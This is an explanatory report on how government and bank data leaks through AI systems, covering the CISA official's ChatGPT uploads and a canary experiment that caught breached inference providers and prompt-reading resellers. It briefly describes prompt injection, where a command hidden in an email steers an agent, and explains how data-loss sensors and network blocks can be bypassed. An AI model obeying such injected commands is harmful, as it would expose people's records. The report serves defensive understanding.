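# AI systems that hold sensitive government or bank data: how the data gets out, and what is not known about how the systems work inside

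## Where sensitive data sits in an AI system, and why the system's behaviour is hard to predict

Governments and banks hold records that they must protect by law, such as tax returns, case files, diplomatic papers and account balances. In recent years both have begun to pass these records through artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of these systems use a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time, using numbers learned from a large body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are assistants built on such models. Records may leave these systems and reach someone with no right to them, which security engineers call exfiltration. Also, nobody, including the companies that build the models, can fully predict what a model will do with the records it receives.

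### One question about a loan

Suppose a bank gives its staff an AI assistant, and an employee asks it whether a customer can postpone her next two loan payments. The model wasn't trained on her loan records, so the software around it searches the bank's files for the loan agreement and payment history. The software copies the relevant passages into one long text, along with the bank's standing instructions and the employee's question, and sends that text to the computer that runs the model, which often belongs to another company. The computer returns the answer that the agreement allows one postponement and the customer still owes £14,200. If the bank has also allowed the assistant to act, the software then logs in to the loan system and moves the payment date.

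The customer's data, or the means of accessing it, can be in five places: the context, the retrieval index, the provider's logs, the credentials and the weights.

The long text is the model's context, which is everything the model receives for one task, including earlier messages. The employee sees part of it in the answer, but the computer's operator could in principle see all of it. This is because ordinary encryption protects text in transit and on disk, and the machine must decrypt the text before the model can work on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with partners including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to protect data during processing too. It recommends secure enclaves, which are areas of hardware that should keep out even the machine's operator.

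The software finds the loan agreement quickly by searching an index it built beforehand. To build the index, it split the bank's documents into passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers, and stored the numbers, usually with a copy of the passage. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Searching the index and placing the results in the context is called retrieval. The bank's administrators can read the index, and so can anyone who steals a copy. Other employees may also see passages that their questions happen to retrieve. Unless the software checks an employee's permissions before copying a passage into the context, the assistant may quote a file reserved for the fraud team to a branch clerk. In June 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the examinations, that US bank supervisors had begun asking lenders whether AI tools can reach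 or infer data beyond authorised limits.

The company that runs the model may also keep logs of questions and answers to trace faults or look for abuse. Its engineers, and perhaps its subcontractors, can then read them, a court can order the company to hand them over, and an intruder can steal them. Some providers promise zero data retention, meaning they do not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing, but the customer usually cannot inspect the provider's machines to check. Organisations often lack good records of their own, too. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies, in which only 48% could produce records of the types of information that had left through AI tools. The security company BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells protection against this problem, so the figure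 deserves some caution.

Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that let an agent, a model that can act through tools, log in to other systems. Although credentials are not customer data, a single token may give access to every loan file in the bank. In a careful design, the surrounding software holds the token and the model only requests actions, so the token never enters the context, where the model could print it. Even then, anyone who can steer the agent can use its access, including an outsider who hides a command in an email that the agent processes, a technique called prompt injection. The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires.

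The last place data can sit is the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The customer's loan is in them only if somebody trained the model on the bank's records. Accounts of AI risk sometimes skip this step. In *What should we know about AI risks?*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service warns that an AI system can use information entered into it and "if prompted skilfully, may reveal it to third parties". But an employee who types a secret into a chatbot puts it in the context and perhaps in the logs, and it enters the weights only if the provider later trains a model on those logs. Someone who opens the file of weights sees only numbers, but any user who can question the model may then be able to extract some of the training text, because models store certain passages closely enough to reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation.

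### How a model turns context into an answer

The software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, the model multiplies the numbers by its weights and mixes information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "owes" come to hold information about which customer owes and how much. The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a standard formula, in which the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i. It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

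In an invented example, a stranger asks the assistant for the customer's balance, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. One begins a refusal and scores 5, one begins a request for proof of identity and scores 3, and one begins the balance itself and scores 1. The formula gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the bank then adds the instruction "never reveal balances to strangers" to the context, and the balance's score falls from 1 to −3, its probability drops to about 0.03%. No finite score would reduce it to zero. The bank can remove the element of chance by setting the software to take the top-scoring token every time, but then any wording that gives the balance the highest score will release it on every attempt.

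The instruction is more text in the same context as the stranger's request, and it works by shifting scores. By contrast, an ordinary banking program has a line of code that stops it if the person asking is not the account holder. A programmer can find that line, read it, and establish what it does for every possible customer.

A language model contains no such line. Training starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them, in a huge number of small steps, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Further training rewards answers that people preferred. The result is billions of numbers. Each output depends on a great many of them, and the same numbers affect many other outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can repeat every multiplication and get the same scores, but they have no description of the calculation that would let them say, as the programmer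 can, that the model will refuse all strangers.

### Interpretability and explainability

The difference between interpretability and explainability has practical consequences for banks, though people often use the words interchangeably. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its behaviour; its results so far are partial. Explainability means giving, for one output, a reason that a customer, an auditor or a supervisor can check.

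A bank can have a reason it can defend to a customer without knowing how the model produced its advice, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the assistant advises against postponing a customer's loan payments and gives the reason that she has missed three instalments since January. The employee can check this against the payment history. If it is correct, the bank can defend the reason to the customer, although nobody has shown that the missed instalments drove the calculation. The model generated the stated reason token by token, just as it generated the advice. Conversely, a researcher might trace the advice to a particular pattern of activity in the model's fortieth layer and still have nothing to tell the customer that she could dispute.

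Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, accepts a modest form of explainability. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports the FCA's view that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI systems in technical detail, but that their customers should understand when a firm uses AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This is reasonable as consumer protection, but it does little to help a security officer judge whether the system will disclose a file.

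The Bank of England met regulated firms in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants said the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Some wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the system. Models bought from third parties are even harder to understand. Nearly half of the British firms using AI in 2024 had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* attributes this mainly to third-party models.

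### What nobody knows about a model

If an organisation must rely on testing because it cannot understand how a model works, it matters what testing can establish. The organisation may not know what the model has stored or what it will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

An administrator can search a database for an account number and delete every record that contains it. A model's weights cannot be searched this way. A tester can ask the model for the account number in a thousand different wordings without getting it, and another wording may still produce it. Erasing the training files afterwards, as the NSA guidance advises for drives that an organisation retires, does not change the trained weights. The dependable course is to keep the record out of training, or to train under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what the model reveals.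 Differential privacy makes the model less accurate.

A model that was never trained on customer records can still disclose one from its context, and it is hard to predict when it will because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 different texts of twenty tokens, so testing can cover only a sample. If a bank runs n independent tests and sees no leak, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of leaks is below roughly 3/n. After 10,000 tests with no leak, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, so an assistant that answers a million questions a month could still leak data about 300 times a month.

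Even this modest guarantee holds only while real questions resemble the test questions, and an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the testers missed. The model may also change, and a clean test result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this expert group, which the Bank convenes, have discussed how little control firms have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

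### The kinds of data at stake

How much a leak matters depends on what leaked, and three classes of data recur in the cases that follow.

Classified information is information that a government has marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on whether officials would expect disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. A reader must have a security clearance and a need to know, and the information may be stored only on systems approved for its level.

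A much larger body of official information is unclassified but still subject to handling restrictions. The US government calls this controlled unclassified information, and older documents are often marked "For Official Use Only". It includes tax returns, police files and sensitive contract papers. Officials may use such material on an ordinary office computer but may not publish it, and a public chatbot counts as an outside party for this purpose.

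Bank customer information covers balances, payments, loan applications and anything else a bank learns about a person by serving them. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to safeguard this information, which can include the fact that someone is a customer. British banks owe their customers a duty of confidence and must also comply with data protection law.

Under the NSA guidance, a model's output should generally carry the same classification as its input, so a summary of a restricted file is also restricted, even if it reads as harmless. This rule is inadequate when a model combines scattered facts, which models are good at, because the combination can be more sensitive than any of its parts. US classification rules have long covered this risk for collections compiled by people, and allow officials to classify a set of individually unclassified items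 if together they reveal something new. An assistant with access to a whole department's files can produce such a collection in seconds, and no one will have marked it as classified.

### How widely governments and banks use these systems

The fullest official count of a government's AI uses comes from the United States, where agencies must report them each year. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Agencies rated 445 of these uses "high-impact", which means they must meet minimum risk-management requirements. Of all the uses listed, 102 run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

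Only 1,818 of the uses in the total had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Part of the growth may also reflect better reporting, and part comes from one agency. NASA listed 425 uses, a rise of about 2,260% according to the trade outlet FedScoop, and that rise makes up more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, so the inventory does not cover the places that hold most classified information.

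Agencies often use AI for routine work. The *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) from the US International Trade Commission, a small agency, lists Copilot for sorting incoming email, summarising meetings and writing first drafts. Each of these tasks puts correspondence or internal discussion into a model's context. Larger departments also use AI to support law enforcement and medical care. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, 54% of the department's total, and 166 health and medical uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

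The best recent figures for banking come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the set of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

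Legal 500 reports that third-party systems made up 39% of firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. For the highly material third-party systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. At these firms, who can read the context and the logs therefore depends largely on the supplier.

They accept this because of the benefits. Firms in the survey ranked efficiency, automation and productivity highest. For customers, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists better fraud detection, more accessible financial support and faster service. Limiting a system's access to data could leave customers less protected from fraud, because the system needs payment records to detect an unusual payment. AI also helps public bodies handle volumes of work that would otherwise need many more staff. The FCA is building AI tools to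 oversee 60,000 firms that come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Without these tools, it would have to find the staff or check fewer firms.

An official refusal would not necessarily keep language models out of a bank either. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that, in a global survey of 300 banking leaders, 92% said their institution had at least one language model developed or run outside its formal governance. SAS and Microsoft, which took part in the research, have software to sell, so the exact percentage may be skewed in their favour. But a bank that withdrew its approved assistant would still have to find those other models and the customer data in them.

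## The US cyber agency chief who put official documents into public ChatGPT

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends the networks of civilian federal agencies. In 2025 it blocked ChatGPT by default, but its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, obtained an exception. That summer he uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, according to officials who spoke anonymously to the news outlet Politico.

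The agency chief had permission to use ChatGPT but uploaded files that he was not allowed to send outside the government. No attacker was involved, and ChatGPT worked as intended. None of the documents was classified, and there is no public evidence that they went further than OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT.

### Two accounts of the summer of 2025

Politico published its story on 27 January 2026. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives the details, which come from four DHS officials. Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025, and three of the officials said he personally asked for access to ChatGPT soon afterwards. DHS was blocking it for most employees at the time because it feared that sensitive information could be kept or reused outside federal systems. In August, cybersecurity sensors detected his uploads and issued automated warnings, several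 in the first week. Senior DHS officials, including the acting general counsel and the chief information officer, then reviewed whether the uploads had done any damage. Gottumukkala also met CISA's lawyers and technology chief to discuss how to handle restricted material.

The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* quotes a different account from CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy. She said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", that his use was "short-term and limited", and that he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception "granted to some employees".

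These dates conflict, because if Gottumukkala stopped in mid-July, he did not upload anything in August. Both sides could still be partly right, since some monitoring software analyses stored traffic in batches and may raise an alert weeks after the event, but the published accounts mention no such delay. DHS's network logs should record the time of each upload and could resolve the conflict, but they are not public.

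The accounts also differ on how unusual his access was. One official said Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand", while McCarthy described an exception that other employees had too. He may have pressed hard for an exception that several people received. In the passages news outlets quoted, McCarthy neither denied that he had uploaded restricted files nor explained what the "DHS controls" were. They could have been monitoring on the agency's network, a setting that kept his chats out of training, or a business account with stricter terms than the public version.

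On 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions, with answers due two weeks later. Grassley asked for a copy of every uploaded document, the unredacted DHS review, any guidance Gottumukkala had received on using ChatGPT, and the reason he had wanted the public version. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

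Later that month, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters (Axios, *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive lists the upload among several controversies during his time in charge, along with a failed polygraph test and a push to remove the agency's chief information officer. The DHS official who confirmed the move praised his work, so the upload may not have been the reason for it. In an 11 June letter to CISA about another leak, Grassley (2026) still referred to "allegations" about ChatGPT and did not mention any reply. After such an exposure, DHS policy requires an investigation and a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. The outcome of the review is unknown.

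It is reasonable to accept that Gottumukkala uploaded restricted files to ChatGPT. Four sources described the upload, and CISA confirmed that he had used ChatGPT and disputed the timing, but did not deny the upload. The sources are anonymous, however, and worked at an agency where he had made enemies. It is still unsettled how many files he uploaded, what they contained and when he uploaded them.

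### What happens to an uploaded file

When a user adds a document to a ChatGPT conversation, the browser sends OpenAI a readable copy. Software on OpenAI's computers then extracts the text and places some or all of it in the model's context. The conversation normally stays in the chat history until the user deletes it.

OpenAI may also train later models on it. ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). In *OpenAI privacy policy*, the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas interprets the US consumer policy in force since 10 September 2026 as covering uploaded files as well as typed text. Users can avoid this by opening a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not use for training. However, OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according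 to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

A user who opts out late gets less protection. Opting out does not remove information that a model has already absorbed, according to the privacy company Incogni, cited in CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*.

Uploading a file to ChatGPT does not let other users search for it. A stranger could get an uploaded contract by using ChatGPT only if OpenAI had trained a model on the conversation and the model had memorised the passage. A later section covers how often models repeat private records from their training. Some news coverage made the danger sound more immediate than it was. The Independent, for example, wrote that data entered into the public version could potentially reach the app's nearly one billion users.

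The stored copy is the more direct risk, because OpenAI's staff or an intruder could read it. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI promises to permanently delete a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless the company must keep the data for legal or security reasons. The next section describes an experiment that tried to check whether providers keep such promises.

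A court order overrode the promise while The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and seeking evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* dates the order to 13 May 2025, the month Gottumukkala arrived at CISA. According to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, the order required OpenAI to preserve certain output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow it. OpenAI stored the preserved material separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

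OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company said it was still holding a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. Both disputed upload dates, mid-July and early August, fall in that period. If Gottumukkala used an ordinary consumer account, pressing "delete" in August would not have erased his conversations from OpenAI's systems, and copies may still exist. This is an inference from the dates and the terms, since OpenAI has not said whose conversations the set contains. The order may have preserved ChatGPT's answers but not the uploaded files, although an answer that summarises a contract can disclose much of it.

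Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that another order in the same lawsuit required OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it cannot include Gottumukkala's. Still, documents that agency staff put into consumer accounts can become part of an unrelated lawsuit.

### Consumer, business and government terms

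A customer can use the same model under very different terms. The table lists the terms for the main versions of ChatGPT and for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to a model. The training terms are from OpenAI's 2026 pages, and the storage terms are from the statement it issued during the lawsuit in 2025.

| Version | Does OpenAI train on the data? | How long does OpenAI keep it? | Did the 2025 order apply? |
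|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | Not by default | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The customer's administrators set the period; up to 30 days after deletion | No |
| API | Not by default | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs; other storage depends on the customer's settings | Yes |
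| API with zero data retention | Not by default | OpenAI does not store prompts or answers | No |

All the deletion periods have exceptions for legal duties. OpenAI made its commitment about training to business customers on a page it updated in January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI enterprise privacy* found the same commitment in July.

By default, OpenAI may train on the conversations of paying Plus and Pro customers, just as it may on those of free users. ChatGPT Business would have kept the contracting files out of training by default, but the preservation order covered that version too. Only Enterprise, its counterpart for education, and zero data retention were exempt from the order. If the "DHS controls" included an Enterprise account, most of the concerns about storage and training would shrink, but the officials described a public version.

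DHS built its own chatbot, DHSChat. According to TechRepublic, the department configured it to keep users' inputs from leaving federal networks. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could install in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the DHS agency that enforces immigration law, also plans an assistant, which it describes as a secure access point to language models.

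A business contract restricts what an outside company may do with a file it receives. An agency-run tool can keep the file from reaching that company, but only if the agency also controls the computers that run the model. If a "secure access point" forwards prompts to a provider's computers, the agency still depends on the provider's terms.

The version of ChatGPT an employee uses also affects who holds the record of the conversation. Investigators can retrieve it themselves from a system the agency runs, but they must rely on the employee or the provider if the employee used a personal account. The version also affects the public's right to see the conversation. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* concludes that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, most clearly covers chats in systems that an agency manages. Chats held only by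 OpenAI are much harder to obtain, because the law generally does not make an agency fetch records it never acquired.

### Which measures would have stopped the upload

CISA's block on ChatGPT would have prevented the upload if it had applied to the director. Such a block works at the agency's connection to the internet, where software checks each requested address against a list and refuses those that are forbidden. It is cheap and reliable on the agency's own computers, but it doesn't cover an employee's phone at home.

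The weak point in this case was the exception, because subordinates had to decide whether to lift a security rule for the head of their own agency. CISA could have let him type questions into ChatGPT but blocked file uploads, since many filtering products can treat the two separately. That would have stopped this upload, but a determined user could still have pasted the text in by hand.

The sensors that raised the warnings appear to have been data-loss prevention software, which detects or blocks protected material as it leaves a network. To inspect encrypted web traffic, the agency has to decrypt it at its own gateway, which it can do for computers it manages. The software then searches for markings such as "for official use only", patterns such as tax numbers, or passages that match a library of protected files. If it finds a match, it can block the transfer, prompt the user to confirm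 it, or let it through and alert the security team.

According to all published accounts, CISA's software did the last of these. The officials described alerts, and none of the accounts mentions a file that the software stopped. If it had blocked every upload, DHS would have had little damage to assess. The agency therefore had software that could detect the uploads, but either had not set it to block them or had exempted the director.

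Security teams often have a good reason for choosing alerts over blocking. Suppose an agency's staff send 100,000 files to outside websites each day, and 20 of them contain restricted material. Software that catches 95% of the restricted files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 19 restricted files and about 1,000 harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags, about 98% of the blocked files will be harmless, and staff will soon demand that the agency turn it off.

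This reasoning is much weaker in the CISA case. The files carried a standard printed marking, and they went to a service the agency already considered unsafe. A rule that blocked marked files only from public chatbots would have interrupted very little legitimate work. It would still have missed a photograph of the screen or a document with its marking removed.

The alerts were still useful because DHS learned of the uploads within weeks at most, if the officials' dates are right, and could ask OpenAI to delete them. Many organisations would not have known, since fewer than half the companies in the BlackFog survey could produce records of what data had left through AI tools.

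DHSChat would have prevented the disclosure to OpenAI if Gottumukkala had used it for these files. But offering an approved tool prevents such disclosures only when the agency also blocks the alternatives, and CISA had lifted its block on ChatGPT.

The government approves commercial cloud services through a separate process, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). It began in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to inspect the same supplier. Assessors check a service against a list of security requirements, including encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring. The requirements become stricter as the potential harm from a breach rises from low to moderate to high. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service for its own data, and other agencies can reuse the assessment.

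FedRAMP authorisation covers a particular service, which may be only one edition of a product. If an agency approves a provider's government edition, that approval does not cover an employee's personal account on the consumer edition. FedRAMP works through purchasing and policy, so the agency has to block the consumer edition to stop employees from using it. The assessment also looks at how well a provider protects its computers, and a good result does not show what the model will disclose to authorised users.

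Another CISA leak shows that even an approved cloud is at risk if its access keys are exposed. According to press reports that Grassley cited in his June letter, a contractor's employee kept passwords and access keys for CISA systems in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Some of the keys opened accounts on GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government customers. The keys reportedly kept working for 48 hours after the repository went offline. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data. Grassley asked the agency what rules governed contractors' use of such sites.

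Separate networks offer the strongest protection. The US government keeps Secret material on a network called SIPRNet and Top Secret intelligence on another called JWICS. Neither connects directly to the public internet, so a user there cannot upload a file to ChatGPT's website. Moving a document out requires removable media or a controlled gateway that checks what passes through. These barriers would have stopped the upload, but they did not apply to unclassified contracting files. The government could not easily extend them to such files, because contracting officers exchange documents with suppliers every day and need an ordinary connection to do it.

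CISA also published joint guidance on AI and data security with the NSA and allied agencies in May 2025, as Gottumukkala was joining. The guidance is addressed to organisations that use AI in their daily work, including civilian federal agencies. It lists ten practices, most of which protect the data that an organisation uses to train or run its own systems. These include tracking where data came from, using digital signatures to detect tampering, and reassessing the risks regularly. The guidance has no instructions for an employee who wants to put an office document into a public chatbot.

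Two of the practices would still have helped. The guidance advises organisations to classify their data and control access to match, which could have supported a rule against sending marked files to ChatGPT. It also recommends data masking, or replacing sensitive details with realistic substitutes. An official who wanted help with the wording of a contract could have replaced the supplier's name, the prices and the technical specifications with invented ones before uploading it. This takes effort, and a reader who knows the field may still identify the contract. Neither practice blocks an upload unless software or staff enforce it as a rule.

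### Does blocking drive staff to unapproved tools?

Critics of blocking argue that employees who find AI useful will turn to personal phones and private accounts, where the agency has no sensors and the consumer terms apply. In their view, an agency should offer a good approved tool and monitor its use, because risks are easier to manage when the agency knows about them.

The Independent cites a Gallup poll in which 12% of American adults reported using AI at work every day, so there is demand for it. The banking survey found language models outside formal governance at 92% of institutions, which suggests that official policy does not decide what staff use. Neither figure shows that blocking public chatbots causes staff to use unapproved tools. Staff may use such tools just as often where nobody has forbidden them. Testing this would require comparing organisations that block public chatbots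 with similar ones that permit them, which the banking survey did not do.

An agency cannot tell from its own network records whether blocking ChatGPT has stopped employees from using it or moved them to their phones, because recorded uploads from office computers will fall to almost nothing either way. It would need other evidence, such as anonymous surveys before and after the block, or checks for AI-written text in documents from staff who have no approved tool.

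The CISA case fits the critics' argument only in part. No one has shown that the block pushed Gottumukkala into secret use. He asked for permission and received it, and sensors detected the uploads because he worked on a monitored network. Without the exception, he might have used DHSChat, given up, or sent the same files from a private device without triggering an alert.

His case is also evidence that providing an approved tool is not enough, since DHS already had its own chatbot when he asked for ChatGPT. The DHS chatbot may have been worse at the work he wanted done, or he may have preferred a product he knew. A better chatbot might have kept the files inside the government if the DHS one was inadequate, but if he was following a habit, CISA would have needed to refuse the exception or block his uploads. An answer to Grassley's second question, on why Gottumukkala wanted the public version,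 would help decide between these explanations.

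## An experiment that tracked two million prompts through AI providers

Customers usually have to take an AI company's word that it does not keep their data. In 2026 a team at Dragos, an American industrial security company, found a way to detect some broken promises from the outside. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer and the creator of the widely used security-testing tool Metasploit, led the work. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team hid traceable secrets in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and zero-data-retention settings that had no effect.

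A prompt often passes through several companies before it reaches a model. Many customers buy access from a router, a company that offers many models through one connection. The router forwards each request to an inference provider, which runs the model. OpenRouter, the router most involved in this case, offered over 500 models from over 80 providers in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter*. A provider may forward the request again, and some marketplaces send it to the cheapest reseller. Every company on the route can read the whole prompt and answer, because ordinary encryption protects the text only between one company and the next.

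### How the experiment worked

From July to November 2026, the team sent its prompts to widely used AI services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a real key to an empty account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Security engineers call this kind of bait a canary. Researchers also plant canaries in training data to measure memorisation, but this team put them in prompts to detect whether anyone used them.

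The team put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If somebody tried a key in October, the team could look up which prompt had carried it, when, to which model and by what route. To learn which resellers were reading prompts, the researchers sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to a login attempt. They also mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and how systems fetched images. Hundreds of these included a system they could not identify.

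When someone uses a canary, it is strong evidence that the prompt was exposed, since nobody could realistically guess an AWS key. An unused canary does not rule out a leak, because a company might store a prompt for years without anyone trying the key inside it. A visit to a web address in the prompt may come from an automatic scanner, without any person seeing the prompt, whereas a login with the key means that someone, or a program working for them, picked out the credential and tried it.

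### Attackers inside the hosting companies

Attackers had broken into at least three companies that host models. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told it, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Dragos has not named the companies.

In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, which gave them about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. They searched the accounts for stored files and more passwords, tried to add their own users, and tried to switch on the AI models that Amazon rents out. In total, the keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The hosting company had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, so Moore inferred that the attackers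 were copying data where it entered the company's systems.

Thieves want cloud keys partly so they can run AI models at the owner's expense. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes an earlier test in which the company Permiso Security posted a bait AWS key on GitHub. Within minutes, someone was using it to run a sex-chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests to the models in two days.

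In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests had the zero-data-retention setting on. An intruder can copy a prompt while the server is processing it, so these thefts do not prove that the hosts broke their promise not to keep the data. Real customers' requests went through the same machines, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

### Resellers who read the prompts

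Some people obtained prompts without breaking in. Several resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts by using the marketplace's standard logging features, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) adds that the sellers the researchers traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to the test servers one attempt at a time. Dragos has not named the marketplace or said that it is connected to OpenRouter.

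The marketplace's pricing may make this worse. A seller who can profit from customers' passwords can afford to undercut an honest competitor, and a system that always picks the cheapest offer will then send that seller more prompts.

### Requests marked for zero data retention

A Chinese AI lab's computers visited the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the privacy settings evidently did not prevent the visits. The lab's computers also visited addresses in prompts sent through some American hosting companies that resold its models, so a customer could send text to an American company and have part of it end up in China.

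Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a Czech summary of reporting by Ars Technica, names the Chinese company MiniMax as one such recipient. In an explanation published on 24 November and summarised by anoni.net, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. The affected requests included some marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had turned this mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also said that, apart from those visits, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

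Software can read an address, visit it and discard it, so an immediate visit would not by itself prove that the address was stored. MiniMax's admission that it logged the addresses is better evidence. Dragos also found one of its links in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after sending it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link, according to *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (Faisal, 2026). If the chat was at MiniMax, an employee may have copied the link from the security log, which would fit the company's explanation. It is not clear whether anyone in the chat had seen the rest of the prompt.

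Zero data retention covers less than a customer might expect, even when every company keeps its promise. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines it as storing no data "for any period of time", but OpenRouter applies the setting only when it chooses a provider to run the model, not to optional tools such as web search. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, excludes documents that customers upload through its separate file service. Those documents stay on the provider's systems until the customer deletes them. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026).

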